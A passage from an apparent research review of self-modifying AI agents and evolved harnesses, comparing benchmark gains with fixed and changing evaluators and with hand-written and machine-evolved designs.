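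The self-modifying agents fit the thesis only partly. Their gains are best supported in coding, where tests determine whether the work succeeds, and least supported in paper writing, where automated reviewers judge it. But developers have also put much effort into improving language models' coding, so the models may do better there for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. There is also no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain on a coding benchmark with a ten-point gain in reviewers' scores.

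Comparisons that keep the same evaluator are more informative. With the same SWE-bench tests, the Darwin machine gained 30 points with its archive and 3 without it. Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent had a median of zero on paper review, although they learned from the same decisions as the full system. So besides a reliable evaluator, the system needs a good way to use the scores and to come up with changes worth testing.

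The Red Queen result on DeepSWE complicates the thesis further. A learned code reviewer is less reliable than a test suite, yet adding one improved the final agent. Perhaps a second opinion that takes little compute helps the search choose between agents that do about equally well on the tests. But the system kept checking the reviewer against patches that people had accepted or rejected, which kept it from drifting. All these cases would fit a weaker version of the thesis, that some part of the loop needs a reliable outside check and that without one the gains soon stop or can't be trusted.

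Better evaluators may not prevent what Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in", where a system keeps improving at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. The Red Queen system can replace its evaluators, but people still choose the tasks and the cases used to judge the evaluators.

### How much the harness matters

All these systems work on the harness, so their value depends partly on how much a harness can add to a given model. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest it can add a lot. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The rule-writing harness of Zeng and colleagues also reached about 99 per cent on the public games.

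The adapted setup could have scored nearly 30 points higher without containing knowledge about the games. A harness can also make a model perform worse, for instance by discarding notes the model needs later, and the adapted setup may mainly have fixed a problem of this kind.

The DeepSWE experiments allow a more detailed comparison, because Iacob and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in three harnesses. The simple one, mini-SWE-agent, was about 100 lines of human-written code. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

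| Effort | Simple hand-written harness | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with a changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The best evolved harness scored 13.3 points higher than the simple one at low effort, but only 2.7 points higher at high effort. The other evolved harness did slightly worse than the simple one at high effort. One explanation is that a good harness makes the model plan and check its work, which it does anyway when it reasons for longer. Another is that both searches took place at low effort, so the harnesses suited that setting best. Running at low effort can still be expensive, because the harness controls how often the model is called.

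More elaborate methods can use a lot of computing power for the improvement they bring. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing power on a question, including votes among several answers, self-correction and debates between models. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times as much computing power.

### Better models and better harnesses

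If a newer model makes an elaborate harness unnecessary, the work that went into the harness has a short life. The Darwin machine's results point both ways. Zhang and colleagues put newer or different models into the harnesses after the search had finished:

| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
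| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting harness raised the score to 32.0 per cent, slightly above what o3-mini had reached after 80 rounds of self-modification. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the evolved harness added only about one point. Someone who agreed with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would have expected this.

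On SWE-bench, however, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the starting harness, but far better in the evolved one. This suggests that a better model doesn't necessarily help if the harness limits it. The starting harness made the agent rewrite a whole file to change one line, which may have been a bigger handicap on large projects than on Polyglot's short exercises.

### Hand-written and machine-written harnesses

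The closest comparison between human and machine designs comes from the Huxley machine. Wang and colleagues ran it for 8,000 tests on SWE-bench Verified, which raised the score of its GPT-5 mini agent from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. They then compared that agent with SWE-agent, a leading hand-written harness, using the same model and 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used. The evolved agent solved 40.1 per cent and SWE-agent 39.6 per cent, a difference of one task. The starting agent solved 34.8 per cent. So the search began with a much simpler design and produced an agent about as good as one written by experts, but not clearly better.

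Iacob and colleagues found something similar with Olympiad proofs. Automated graders gave their evolved system an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline that people had designed for such problems. Excluding the grader that had evolved in the same system from the average, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. The hand-designed pipeline earned full marks on 55.0 per cent of the proofs, compared with 48.3 per cent for the evolved system, although the sample was too small for this difference to mean much.

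A search can also start from a human design. When Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents a hand-written program for grading Olympiad solutions, 200 rounds of changes raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. The old program tended to grade nearly correct solutions as fully correct, and the new one did this less often. This seems a sensible way to divide the work where a good human design exists, since the search doesn't have to rediscover what people know.

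Language models do much worse when they write procedures without this kind of search. Chen and colleagues cite results from SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents' written skills, in which human-written skills raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points and model-written skills made no measurable difference. Several newer systems therefore have the model test and revise its skills before using them. The evolved harnesses had the same advantage on a larger scale. The search that produced Wang and colleagues' harness had used thousands of tests before they compared it with SWE-agent.
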